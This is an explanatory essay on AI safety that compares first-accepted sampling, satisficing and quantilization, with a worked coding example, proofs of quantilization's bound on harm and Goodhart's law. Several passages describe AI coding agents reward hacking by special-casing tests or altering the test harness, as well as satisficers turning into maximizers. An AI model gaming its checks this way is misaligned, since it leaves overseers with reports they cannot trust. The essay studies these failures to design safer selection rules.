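# Accepting the first output that passes a check, compared with quantilization

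## Four ways to choose an output when the score misses some harms

In first-accepted sampling, a system draws outputs from a model one at a time, checks each one, and returns the first that passes. Someone who reruns a language model until its code passes the tests is using this procedure.

Few checks are perfect, so an output can pass one and still do harm. First-accepted sampling resembles quantilization, a rule that the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring option. Both draw at random from outputs that did well. Quantilization has a proved limit on expected harm, and whether that limit also applies to first-accepted sampling depends on details of the check and the model. A small example shows most of these details.

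### A model that writes code and the tests that grade it

When a language model writes a program on request, it picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it learned in training, so the same request can produce a different program each time. The base distribution gives the probability of each possible program when nobody selects among them.

A test suite then runs the program and scores it out of 100. Some tests cover unusual inputs and speed, so a program that does its job can still lose a few points. The score is a proxy for what the programmer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists passing unit tests as a common proxy in machine learning, along with user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation.

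Hidden cost is the harm that the score misses, and it is never negative. If a program crashes and the tests catch it, the hidden cost is zero because the low score already reflects the fault. The hidden cost is large if the program passes and then corrupts a customer's files. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, gave another example in *New paper*, its announcement of Taylor's work: an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a market crash. The essay *when to use quantilization* makes the same distinction by giving each action an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer did not. The sum U + I is what matters. In Taylor's original setting, I is zero or negative, so hidden cost is −I.

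A check is a rule that accepts or rejects an output, often based on whether its score reaches a threshold. The pass region is the set of outputs the check accepts, and the pass rate, p, is the probability that a single draw is in that region.

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes one way to build a check that separates good programs from bad ones. The team takes a change that developers have merged into a real project and splits it into the fix and the tests that came with it. They keep the tests as a check only if they fail on the old, faulty code and pass on the repaired code. This ensures that the check can tell those two versions apart, but the tests may not match what the task description asked for, and an incorrect program may still pass. An exploit is an output that passes the check without doing what the check was meant to ensure.

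The example has five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken draft | 0.60 | 40 | 0 |
| Plain working solution | 0.30 | 90 | 0 |
| Polished solution | 0.09 | 95 | 0 |
| Code that special-cases the tests | 0.009 | 99 | 10 |
| Code that alters the test harness | 0.001 | 100 | 100 |

Special-casing means the program recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without using a general method, so it fails on any other input. The harness is the software that runs the tests and records the results. A program that alters the harness can make it report a perfect score for any code, including code written later.

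Without any selection, the expected hidden cost of one draw is the sum of each probability times its cost. The first three rows contribute nothing, which leaves

0.009 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19.

The harness row adds slightly more to this total than the special-casing row, although it turns up only once in a thousand draws.

Both exploits occur in practice, though the probabilities here are only illustrative. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often coding agents cheat, makes it easy for agents to hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes models from several developers trying to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, often with success.

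The table may understate how often exploits occur. It gives the two exploits a combined frequency of 1%, but when the Qwen Team reviewed one of its own models' runs on training tasks, it found overfitting to visible tests (the nearest match to special-casing) in 30% of runs and tampering with the harness in 8.25%. The table also overstates how reliably exploits score well. It ranks every exploit above every honest solution because selecting by score does the most harm in that arrangement, but a real score does not rank them this way. In the Qwen Team's review, runs with harness tampering passed 41% of the time, against 60% for all runs, in an environment that the team had already hardened against some shortcuts.

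### The four rules

A maximizer, or argmax, returns the output with the highest score. Here it always returns the code that alters the harness, which has a hidden harm of 100, about 526 times the base figure of 0.19.

A satisficer returns an output whose score reaches a threshold, but the definition does not specify which one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s by combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He used it for people who search until they find an acceptable option.

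A quantilizer ranks outputs by score, takes them from the top until their base probabilities add up to q, and samples from those outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, the selected outputs from the table are the harness code, the special-casing code and the polished solution, whose probabilities sum to exactly 0.1, and the quantilizer picks the polished solution nine times in ten. MIRI describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer when its base distribution reflects human behavior. It also reports Taylor's result that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution.

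First-accepted sampling draws independently from the base distribution until an output passes the check, then returns that output. It doesn't require ranking outputs or knowing in advance what fraction will pass. In a post on the mathematics of proxy objectives, OpenAI mentions the same method (take the first sample that lands in a chosen subset) as an example of how to measure the amount of optimization. Statisticians usually call this method rejection sampling, but OpenAI uses that name in its post for best-of-N, a different method that draws a fixed number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

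All four rules change how often each output appears. The density ratio measures this change as an output's probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution. The maximizer raises the harness code's probability from 0.001 to 1, so the code's density ratio is 1,000. Every other output has a ratio of 0 because the maximizer never returns it.

A rule's multiplier is the largest density ratio it produces, and it is the most by which selection can multiply expected hidden harm. In the example, the maximizer's multiplier is 1,000. Expected hidden harm increases only 526-fold because nearly half of it in the base distribution came from the special-casing code, which the maximizer never returns.

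The multiplier could be far larger than 1,000, because nothing in the definition of a maximizer limits it. Suppose the harness code were a thousand times rarer, with a probability of one in a million, and a thousand times worse, with a cost of 100,000, and suppose the leftover probability went to the broken draft. The base cost would still be 0.19, because the harness code would still contribute 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.10. An engineer who sampled the model a few thousand times would probably never see the exploit, but the maximizer's cost would be 100,000. In the terms of *when to use quantilization*, a rule that settles on one fixed action may land on one with unlimited "counterfeit utility", however low the average cost of the base distribution is.

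### Why the highest score tends to be a bad sign

The example gives its most harmful output the top score, and there are general reasons to expect something similar outside the example. They are known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

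*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Two of them require only selection, which the paper models as a threshold where a regulator permits only states of the world in which a metric reaches some value c. This threshold is a check in the sense used here, so both mechanisms apply to accepting the first output that passes as well as to maximization.

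The milder of the two is regressional. If a score equals true value plus random error, then picking high scores also picks errors that happen to raise the score. When value and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an output that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points above average in true value, and error accounts for the other 10. Selecting harder still raises the expected true value, but by half as much as it raises the score.

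Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. The score tracks value well over the ordinary range, but selection pushes into a region where the relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads wind speed too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. In the coding example, the relationship breaks down just above a score of 95. If one unit of hidden cost cancels one point of score, the true values of the five outputs, from the top row to the bottom, are 40, 90, 95, 89 and 0. Every extra point of score is a real improvement up to the polished solution, after which the points come from cheating. The correlation between score and true value across the base distribution is still about 0.99, because an output that appears once in a thousand draws hardly affects it. Yet the output with the highest score is the worst of the five. *How Could AI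 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation in some reference distribution does not establish that whatever maximizes the proxy also maximizes the target.

In the remaining two mechanisms, someone's action changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. The causal mechanism includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes the grades but the students learn nothing more. The adversarial mechanism involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Altering the test harness has elements of both, and the mechanisms often occur together.

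The pattern of early gains and later losses also turns up in the training of language models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, a high proxy reward goes with genuine quality early in training, and the connection fails once the model reaches outputs unlike those on which the proxy was reliable. OpenAI puts a rough figure on the turning point. In settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats from its starting distribution before the true objective began to fall. (A nat is a unit of the distance between two distributions. Keeping only outputs with a base probability of p moves a model by the natural logarithm of 1/p, so 10 nats corresponds to keeping about one output in 22,000.)

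A flawed score can still be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that Goodhart effects depend on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment, and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its formal model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that even with modest information, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present level of performance. In the coding example, ignoring the scores would produce a broken draft 60% of the time, so there is plenty to gain from selecting by score, provided that the selection stops before the last two rows or at least does not favor them too heavily.

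Sampling from the model without selection has an expected hidden cost of 0.19, and maximizing the score has a hidden cost of 100. First-accepted sampling can reach either figure, because a check that accepts everything leaves the base distribution unchanged, while a check that requires a score of 100 means the altered harness is returned every time. Where does the hidden cost fall under checks that people would actually use, and what, if anything, keeps it near 0.19?

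## Satisficing: why settling for enough gives no bound on harm by itself

Satisficing means stopping the search once an output is good enough, and first-accepted sampling is one way to do this. It avoids the need to find the highest-scoring output, which may be harmful, but it doesn't by itself bound harm, because the first good-enough output found may be harmful too. In the coding example, that output could be the code that alters the test harness.

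### Simon's homeowner and chess player

Economists in the 1950s commonly assumed that people know their options, rank every outcome and compute the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people can do these computations in complicated situations. He proposed a less demanding method, in which the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. A homeowner might decide that any price over $15,000 is satisfactory and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. Simon also tried the method on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves from such a position, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for a clearly winning line.

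The word "satisfice" appeared in Simon's 1956 sequel, on the environments in which organisms choose. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, traces the idea to the 1955 paper. Simon called the threshold an "aspiration level", which rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

Simon saw that the result depends on the order of the search. The homeowner receives offers in a definite sequence, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, and Simon noted that when a position contains several, no theory predicts which one the player will examine first. The order hardly matters in chess, since every forced mate wins the game, but it matters a great deal when some satisfactory options do hidden harm.

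Stopping at the first acceptable option can even be a way to maximize. In an appendix, Simon worked out how a homeowner who knows the probabilities of all future offers can get the highest expected sale price. The owner sets each day's minimum at the sale price they can expect from waiting, then sells on the first day that the best offer exceeds that day's minimum.

### A threshold on outcomes or on expected utility

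When the result of a choice is uncertain, Simon's rule accepts an option only if every outcome it could lead to is satisfactory. An essay in the Cambridge University Press volume *Satisficing and Maximizing* defends a similar rule with the example of a bettor at a racetrack, who can put $10 on either of two horses or make no bet. A bettor who would be satisfied with keeping the money does not need to know the odds, because not betting guarantees that outcome.

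The other reading puts the threshold on expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), which shaped much of the later discussion in AI safety, uses this definition. If an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made 10, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A commenter pointed out that the definition also allows a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The gamble passes because its expected yield is 10, whereas a threshold on the outcome would reject it because it will almost certainly produce nothing.

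Armstrong set the outcome threshold aside because he regarded an agent that uses one as a maximizer with a bounded utility function. If every outcome above the threshold has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has 0, the agent maximizes its probability of clearing the threshold. It could keep recounting its paperclips indefinitely, since each count makes it slightly more certain that it has enough. Simon's rule avoids the endless recounting if some option guarantees success, but it can still lead to a bad choice. If a few of the tests in the coding example depend on timing and occasionally fail, an honest program might score at least 90 on 98% of runs, while the program that alters the harness scores at least 90 on every run. A rule that requires a guaranteed pass then accepts only the program that alters the harness. A threshold of 90 on the expected score may admit both programs, which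 is better but still doesn't exclude the harmful one.

### Why the definition lets a maximizer in

The basic objection to satisficing as a safety measure is that a satisficer may take any plan that reaches its threshold. If any plan reaches the threshold, the plan with the highest expected utility does too. The definition therefore allows a satisficer to choose the maximizing plan, or to build a maximizer and leave the work to it.

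This argument shows what a satisficer could do, without giving a probability. Armstrong argued for a stronger conclusion, that an agent able to rewrite itself can easily satisfice by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so having one serves the goal at least as well as having a satisficer. If the agent's own strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier route. He concluded that designers should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless they have programmed very good restrictions against this change. His conclusion also assumes that the agent can rewrite itself or build a successor, and that its search favors plans that are easy to carry out.

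A commenter called BruceyB described a case where a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she cannot refuse the 9, because it meets her target, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer.

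Other commenters replied that Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she chose a complete strategy before the toss, because she could plan to refuse the first offer. But in this game she would still act exactly as a maximizer would. In games where several strategies reach the target, her choice depends on the tie-breaking rule she started with.

Armstrong came to see the missing tie-breaker as the main problem. In *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015), he imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent might just press the button. It might also turn itself into a maximizer first, or send out a subagent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these fit the definition of a satisficer equally well, so a designer who wants the agent to do the minimum has to specify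 that separately.

One possible specification is an upper limit on the score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives an agent an interval in which its expected total should fall, and treats a satisficer as the special case where the interval extends to the highest achievable value. Lowering the top of the interval excludes the maximizing plan, which removes the second premise of the objection. In the coding example, accepting only scores from 90 to 95 would exclude both exploits, because the example gives them the highest scores. But real exploits often score no better than honest work, and an upper limit on the score does not limit harm that the score doesn't measure.

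### The reply from quantilization

A quantilizer has a built-in tie-breaking rule because it samples from its top fraction in proportion to the base distribution. MIRI used this to answer the objection, arguing that maximizing can be an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. A satisficer needs a certain level of utility, which it can get by handing the job to a maximizer. A quantilizer has to return each plan with a particular probability, and a plan's high utility cannot raise that probability without limit.

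Suppose delegating to a maximizer has the highest expected utility of any plan, but the base distribution produces that plan only once in a million draws. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every plan in its top tenth ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it would delegate once in 100,000 draws. This low rate depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution came from programmers who hand 5% of their problems to an automated optimizer, and those plans scored well, the quantilizer could delegate half the time. MIRI's condition is that delegation must be "bizarre" under the base distribution.

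Randomizing among good options does not remove every worry about satisficing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, across most utility functions, decision rules generally tend to favor larger sets of options, and its results cover satisficing and quantilization as well as maximizing. Since gaining power usually keeps more options open, a rule can favor gaining power without maximizing anything. MIRI's narrower reply is that when the base distribution rarely proposes a plan, there is a limit on how much more often a quantilizer will choose it.

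### Three satisficers with the same threshold

In the coding example, much depends on the tie-breaker. Three programs each accept any output that scores at least 90 and stop at the first one they find. Four of the five outputs are acceptable, with a combined base probability of 0.4.

The first program uses first-accepted sampling. Each acceptable output becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely as before. The special-casing code rises from 0.9% to 2.25%, and the harness code from 0.1% to 0.25%, so the expected hidden cost is

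0.0225 × 10 + 0.0025 × 100 = 0.475.

This is 2.5 times the base figure of 0.19, the most that a multiplier of 2.5 allows.

The second program tries known techniques for passing tests in a fixed order, starting with altering the harness. The first output scores 100, so the program stops. The hidden harm is 100, the same as the maximizer's, even though no satisficer could search less. If the plain working solution had come first, the harm would have been zero.

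The third program starts with the broken draft, which scores 40, and revises it until the score reaches the threshold of 90. Each revision adds 60 points, so the program stops after one step, at 100, with the harness code. If each revision added 50 points, it would stop at 90 with the plain solution. With the same threshold, the step size determines whether the hidden cost is 0 or 100.

So the limit on harm comes from drawing outputs in proportion to their base probabilities, not from stopping early. Choosing outputs at random in some other way is not enough. Suppose the second program shuffled its list of five outputs before starting. Each of the four acceptable outputs would then be equally likely to be accepted, and the expected hidden cost would be (0 + 0 + 10 + 100)/4 = 27.5. The shuffle raises the harness code's probability from 0.001 to 0.25, a density ratio of 250, because it doesn't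 depend on how rare that code is in the base distribution.

Putting an honest program at the top of the list would often work, but the engineer would have to know which programs are honest. Any fixed choice has the weakness that *when to use quantilization* identifies in maximizers, and for a language model the multiplier is large. A program made of 200 pieces of text, each of which the model would choose with a probability of 0.9, has a base probability of about one in 1.4 billion. A rule that always returns that program therefore has a multiplier of about 1.4 billion, however ordinary the program looks.

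### "Satisficing alignment" in language models

"Satisficing" refers to a different procedure in some recent methods. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which steers a language model as it writes by maximizing one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold on average. The paper presents this as Simon's principle, but Simon's 1955 rule for several criteria sets a threshold for each and maximizes none.

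The case for a threshold came from a small experiment in which researchers generated 20 responses to each test prompt with the model Zephyr-7B-β. They scored the responses with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 whether each response was harmless. GPT-4 approved more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher. The researchers concluded that raising a response's harmlessness score above about −12 is unnecessary. But some responses that pass this threshold may still be ones GPT-4 would judge harmful, up to about one in ten on those figures.

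At each point in a response, SITAlign considers the ten most likely next pieces of text and estimates the rewards that the finished response would earn with each. It raises the probability of pieces with higher estimated helpfulness, adding weight for harmlessness when needed to meet the threshold, and draws the next piece from the adjusted probabilities. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of a baseline model. SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness 22.3% more often than a leading method that maximizes a weighted mix of rewards. It also met its target of winning or tying half the time on harmlessness, although the other method did better on that measure.

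SITAlign differs from accepting the first passing output in two ways that matter for hidden cost. Its thresholds apply to averages, so a single response can fall below them, whereas the check in first-accepted sampling applies to each output. SITAlign also keeps favoring higher values of its main reward, however high they already are. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar method, which looks for the smallest safety penalty that keeps the expected cost within a limit, because a larger one would reduce helpfulness unnecessarily. The thresholds in both methods restrain only harms that someone has built a model to measure, so they don't restrain hidden cost.

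The coding example gives a sense of the difference. Let the test score be the main reward, suppose all five outputs meet the secondary thresholds, and treat the whole program as a single choice. A rule of SITAlign's form then returns each output with a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(score/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 5, the harness code's probability rises from 0.1% to 1.2%, and the expected hidden cost is about 2.1. With β = 1, the harness code comes up 20% of the time and the cost is about 27. Drawing until an output scores 90 had a cost of 0.475, because that rule treats a score of 100 no better than a score of 90. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing alignment reduces the over-optimization of rewards. In this example the secondary thresholds do nothing to reduce it, and the only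 restraint is the penalty.

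## Quantilization: its bound on expected harm and what the bound assumes

Taylor's guarantees for quantilizers all follow from a cap on the density ratio: however high an output scores, its ratio cannot exceed 1/q.

### The definition, including ties

B(a) is the base probability of an output a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The quantilizer goes through the outputs from the highest score down, giving each a probability of B(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The last of these outputs often gets less than B(a)/q, because it gets only the probability that is left.

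In the coding example with q = 0.2, the harness code, the special-casing code and the polished solution have a combined base probability of 0.1, so dividing by q gives them a combined probability of 0.5. The plain working solution comes next. Dividing its base probability of 0.3 by q would give 1.5, which is impossible, so it gets the remaining 0.5.

Several outputs can tie at the point where the probability runs out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts tied outputs in an arbitrary order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids the arbitrary choice with a formula. Let M be the lowest score for which the outputs scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. Then

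- Q(a) = B(a)/q if a scores above M,
- Q(a) = (B(a)/q) × (q − B(above M))/B(at M) if a scores exactly M,
- Q(a) = 0 if a scores below M.

Here B(above M) and B(at M) are the total base probabilities of the outputs scoring above M and exactly M. Suppose the plain solution were two programs, both scoring 90, with base probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. At q = 0.2 the formula gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6, which preserves their two-to-one ratio. An arbitrary tie-breaking order might give the entire 1/2 to the rarer program. The cap would still hold, but that program's density ratio would be 5 instead of 1.67.

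### The bound on expected hidden cost

The first of the proof's two steps shows that Q(a) is at most B(a)/q for every output a. If a scores above M, the two are equal. If it scores below M, the quantilizer never returns it, so Q(a) is 0. If it scores exactly M, the extra factor in the formula is at most 1, because the outputs scoring M or more have total base probability at least q.

The second step multiplies both sides by the hidden cost c(a) and adds up over all outputs:

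Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ B(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q. Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is never negative. The proof does not require knowing which outputs are harmful, and it places no limit on the harm a single output can do.

In the coding example, a 0.1-quantilizer returns the special-casing code with probability 0.09 and the harness code with probability 0.01, so its expected hidden cost is

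0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9,

exactly ten times the base figure of 0.19. The cost reaches the bound because all the hidden cost in the example lies in the top tenth. If the broken draft carried some of it, the quantilizer would avoid that part and its cost would be less than ten times the base figure.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose a designer trusts the base distribution to have a low average hidden cost, k, but doesn't know which outputs carry it. A selection rule's multiplier is the largest factor by which it raises any output's probability above the base distribution. In the worst case, the output with the largest increase carries all the hidden cost, and the rule's expected hidden cost is its multiplier times k. A rule with a multiplier of 20 therefore cannot match the guarantee of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose multiplier is at most 10. This is the first of two optimality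 results.

A rule that sometimes returns an output with a base probability of zero has no guarantee, because that output could be arbitrarily harmful without adding anything to k. Carey points out that this affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization. If such a method picks the single action with the best weighted sum of the two objectives, and the actions form a continuum where each has a base probability of zero, its possible loss is unlimited.

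The second result is that the quantilizer has the highest expected score among all rules with a multiplier of at most 1/q. Suppose a rule within this cap gives some probability to one output while a higher-scoring output is still below its cap. Moving probability from the first to the second raises the expected score. A rule that can't be improved this way must have every output above some score at its cap and every output below that score at zero probability, which makes it a quantilizer.

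"Optimal" here means optimal for someone who doesn't know which outputs are harmful. A rule that always returns the plain working solution has a multiplier of 1/0.3 = 3.33 and a score of 90. A quantilizer with the same multiplier (q = 0.3) has an expected score of 91.8. Both have a worst-case hidden cost of 0.19/0.3 = 0.63, so the quantilizer is better by this standard. But in the example the quantilizer's actual hidden cost is 0.63 and the plain solution's is zero, so an engineer who knew the plain solution was harmless would do better to always return it.

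### How small q should be

Neither result picks a value of q. A smaller q raises the expected score and weakens the limit on harm. If one unit of hidden cost cancels one point of score, the coding example gives these totals:

| q | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base distribution) | 60.54 | 0.19 | 60.35 |
| 0.4 | 91.35 | 0.475 | 90.88 |
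| 0.1 | 95.41 | 1.9 | 93.51 |
| 0.01 | 99.10 | 19 | 80.10 |
| 0.001 (the maximizer) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Of the q values in the table, 0.1 works best, and no value between the rows does better. The quantilizer returns many broken drafts at q = 1 and only exploits at q = 0.01.

A designer wouldn't have the hidden cost column, but could still choose q from the scores and an estimate of k by maximizing the expected score minus k/q. In the example, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee when k is between about 0.04 and 0.54, and q = 0.4 is best from there up to about 20.5. Above 20.5, the best choice is to sample from the base distribution unchanged. A rough estimate of k may be enough here, since the same q is best over a more than tenfold range of k, but that range is wide partly because the example has so few outputs.

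When k is above zero, q should almost never shrink all the way to zero, because the penalty k/q grows without limit as q falls. The expected score would have to grow at least as fast to make up for it, which is impossible for a score with a maximum, such as a test result out of 100.

### An adversary who chooses the true objective

Taylor gave a second account of quantilizers, which starts from Goodhart's law instead of hidden harm. In this account, the score is an estimate of some true value, and the designer knows only that its average absolute error is at most k under the base distribution. An adversary then picks the true values, within that limit, to make the designer's rule do as badly as possible.

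The adversary would never make an output's true value higher than its score, because that would help the designer and use up part of the allowed error. The overestimate is therefore never negative and averages at most k, just like hidden cost, so the best rule for the designer is again a quantilizer for some q.

In this version, the designer can also choose to do nothing. If that is worth zero, the designer should act only when the best quantilizer guarantees more than zero. In the coding example, the guarantee stays positive until the average error reaches 60.54 points, which is the base distribution's expected score.

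The answer depends on how the designer measures error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the average squared error instead. Rare outputs then can't be as badly wrong, because squaring makes one large error use up far more of the limit than many small ones. They prove that a rule with no flat cap gives the best achievable guarantee, up to a constant factor. Above a cutoff, this rule raises each output's density ratio in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 90 in the coding example, the polished solution becomes 9.2 times as likely as under the base distribution, the special-casing code 16.6 times and the harness code 18.5 times. A 0.1-quantilizer makes all three 10 times as likely.

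In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) limit the adversary differently, by requiring the true reward to have a given correlation with the score under a reference policy, which corresponds to the base distribution. They derive the worst such reward and train against it. The guarantee weakens as the new policy moves away from the reference policy, and does so faster when the correlation is weaker.

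Applied to the coding example, their formula shows that a high correlation between score and true value can guarantee little. For a 0.1-quantilizer, a correlation of 0.99 guarantees an improvement of about 26 points in true value over the base distribution, and the actual improvement is 33. For the maximizer, the same correlation allows a loss of about 65 points, and the actual loss is 60. As with quantilization, the guarantee covers only policies that do things the reference policy sometimes does. Liu and colleagues note that the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily bad for any other behavior.

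### What happens when the hidden part can be good

Carey drops the assumption made so far that the hidden part of an output's value can only be harmful. In his "robust reward problem", the hidden reward added to the score can be positive or negative. The designer also has a set of demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should show it in the demonstrations. The task is to find the rule with the best worst-case total over every hidden reward consistent with these facts.

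If hidden rewards are never positive, this is Taylor's problem and a quantilizer is best. Carey extends the result to hidden rewards of up to some positive limit c, but the guarantee weakens quickly. The quantilizer's expected hidden reward is then at least

−k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.19 and q = 0.1, allowing hidden benefits of one point per output raises the worst-case loss from 1.9 to 10.9, because benefits can conceal harms in the average. An average harm of 0.19 might mean that every output does 0.19 points of harm, or that most outputs have a hidden benefit of one point and a few do serious damage. In the second case, the quantilizer might keep the damaging outputs and discard most of the beneficial ones.

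In the next case, hidden rewards have a floor of −c but no ceiling. Maximizing guarantees the top score minus c, while imitating, which means sampling from the base distribution unchanged, guarantees the average base score minus k. Carey proves that no rule can beat the better of these two guarantees. Take the output to which a rule gives the lowest probability relative to the base distribution. The rule is a mixture of the base distribution and some other distribution that never produces that output. The adversary gives that output a hidden reward large enough to keep the base average at −k and sets the hidden reward of every other output to −c. The rule's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of the guarantees from imitating and maximizing.

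Suppose the floor in the coding example is −100. The adversary can give all three outputs in the top tenth a hidden reward of −100, which lowers the base average by 10, and then give the broken draft a hidden reward of 16.35, which raises it by 9.81. The average is still −0.19, so the demonstrations look fine. But a 0.1-quantilizer returns only outputs from the top tenth, so it never returns the broken draft and loses 100 points every time.

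When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Every other rule returns some output more often than the base distribution does and another less often. The adversary can attach as large a loss as it likes to the first output and a balancing gain to the second.

The next table compares the guaranteed totals (score plus hidden reward) for the example's scores and base probabilities. It assumes an average hidden reward of −0.19 and ignores the example's actual hidden costs.

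| Possible hidden rewards | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never positive | 93.51 | −90 | 60.35 |
| At least −20, no upper limit | 75.41 | 80 | 60.35 |
| At least −100, no upper limit | −4.59 | 0 | 60.35 |
| No limit either way | None | None | 60.35 |

Imitation has the same guarantee in every row, while the quantilizer has the best guarantee only in the first. The case for quantilization therefore depends heavily on the claim that the score may overestimate an output but never underestimates it by much. Carey also tested quantilizers on simulated tasks, including some where they had no guarantee.

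The claim can be reasonable for a narrow task. A program that passes 90 of its 100 tests rarely gives the customer an enormous benefit that the tests don't measure. The claim is harder to defend for an AI system that acts widely in the world, because ordinary actions can have large, unforeseen consequences, both good and bad. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games.

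### The comparison with an optimizer limited to a few bits

In 2021 a critic argued that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer that can send only a short message. The message has about log2(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 10 for q = 0.001.

A quantilizer and an optimizer that picks the best strategy it can describe in n bits can each roughly match the other. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies are that short, so if the base distribution favors short descriptions, the best of them has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must do at least as well. Conversely, suppose a fixed pseudorandom program draws a long list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ is in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and the first of these probably appears within a few times 2ⁿ entries. An optimizer can therefore name it by its position on the list, which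 takes about n bits, plus a constant number of bits for the program. The critic also judged quantilizers a failure because MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied with the idea.

However, this comparison is of the two systems' scores, and equal scores don't imply equal harm. Three bits are enough to specify any of the five outputs in the coding example, so an optimizer that can send three bits would select the harness code every time, with a hidden cost of 100. The corresponding quantilizer, with q = 1/8, has an expected hidden cost of 1.52.

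A defender of the criticism could answer that this code is unfair because it gives a rare output as short a name as a common one. Suppose instead that an output's name has about log2(1/B(a)) bits. The harness code then needs a ten-bit name, and with only three bits the optimizer can name just the broken draft and the plain solution. It returns the plain solution, with a multiplier of 3.3, within the quantilizer's limit of 8. With such a code the bit limit does bound harm, but only because the base distribution determines the lengths of the names.

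The unspecified constant also matters, because ten additional bits correspond to dividing q by 1,024, which multiplies the bound on harm by 1,024. For useful values of q, the constant could be larger than the term it is added to.

The criticism is stronger as a point about usefulness. Selecting the best tenth of the base distribution adds only 3.3 bits of selection. If the base distribution almost never produces a good answer, a quantilizer with a safe q won't produce one often either.

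### A language model as the base distribution

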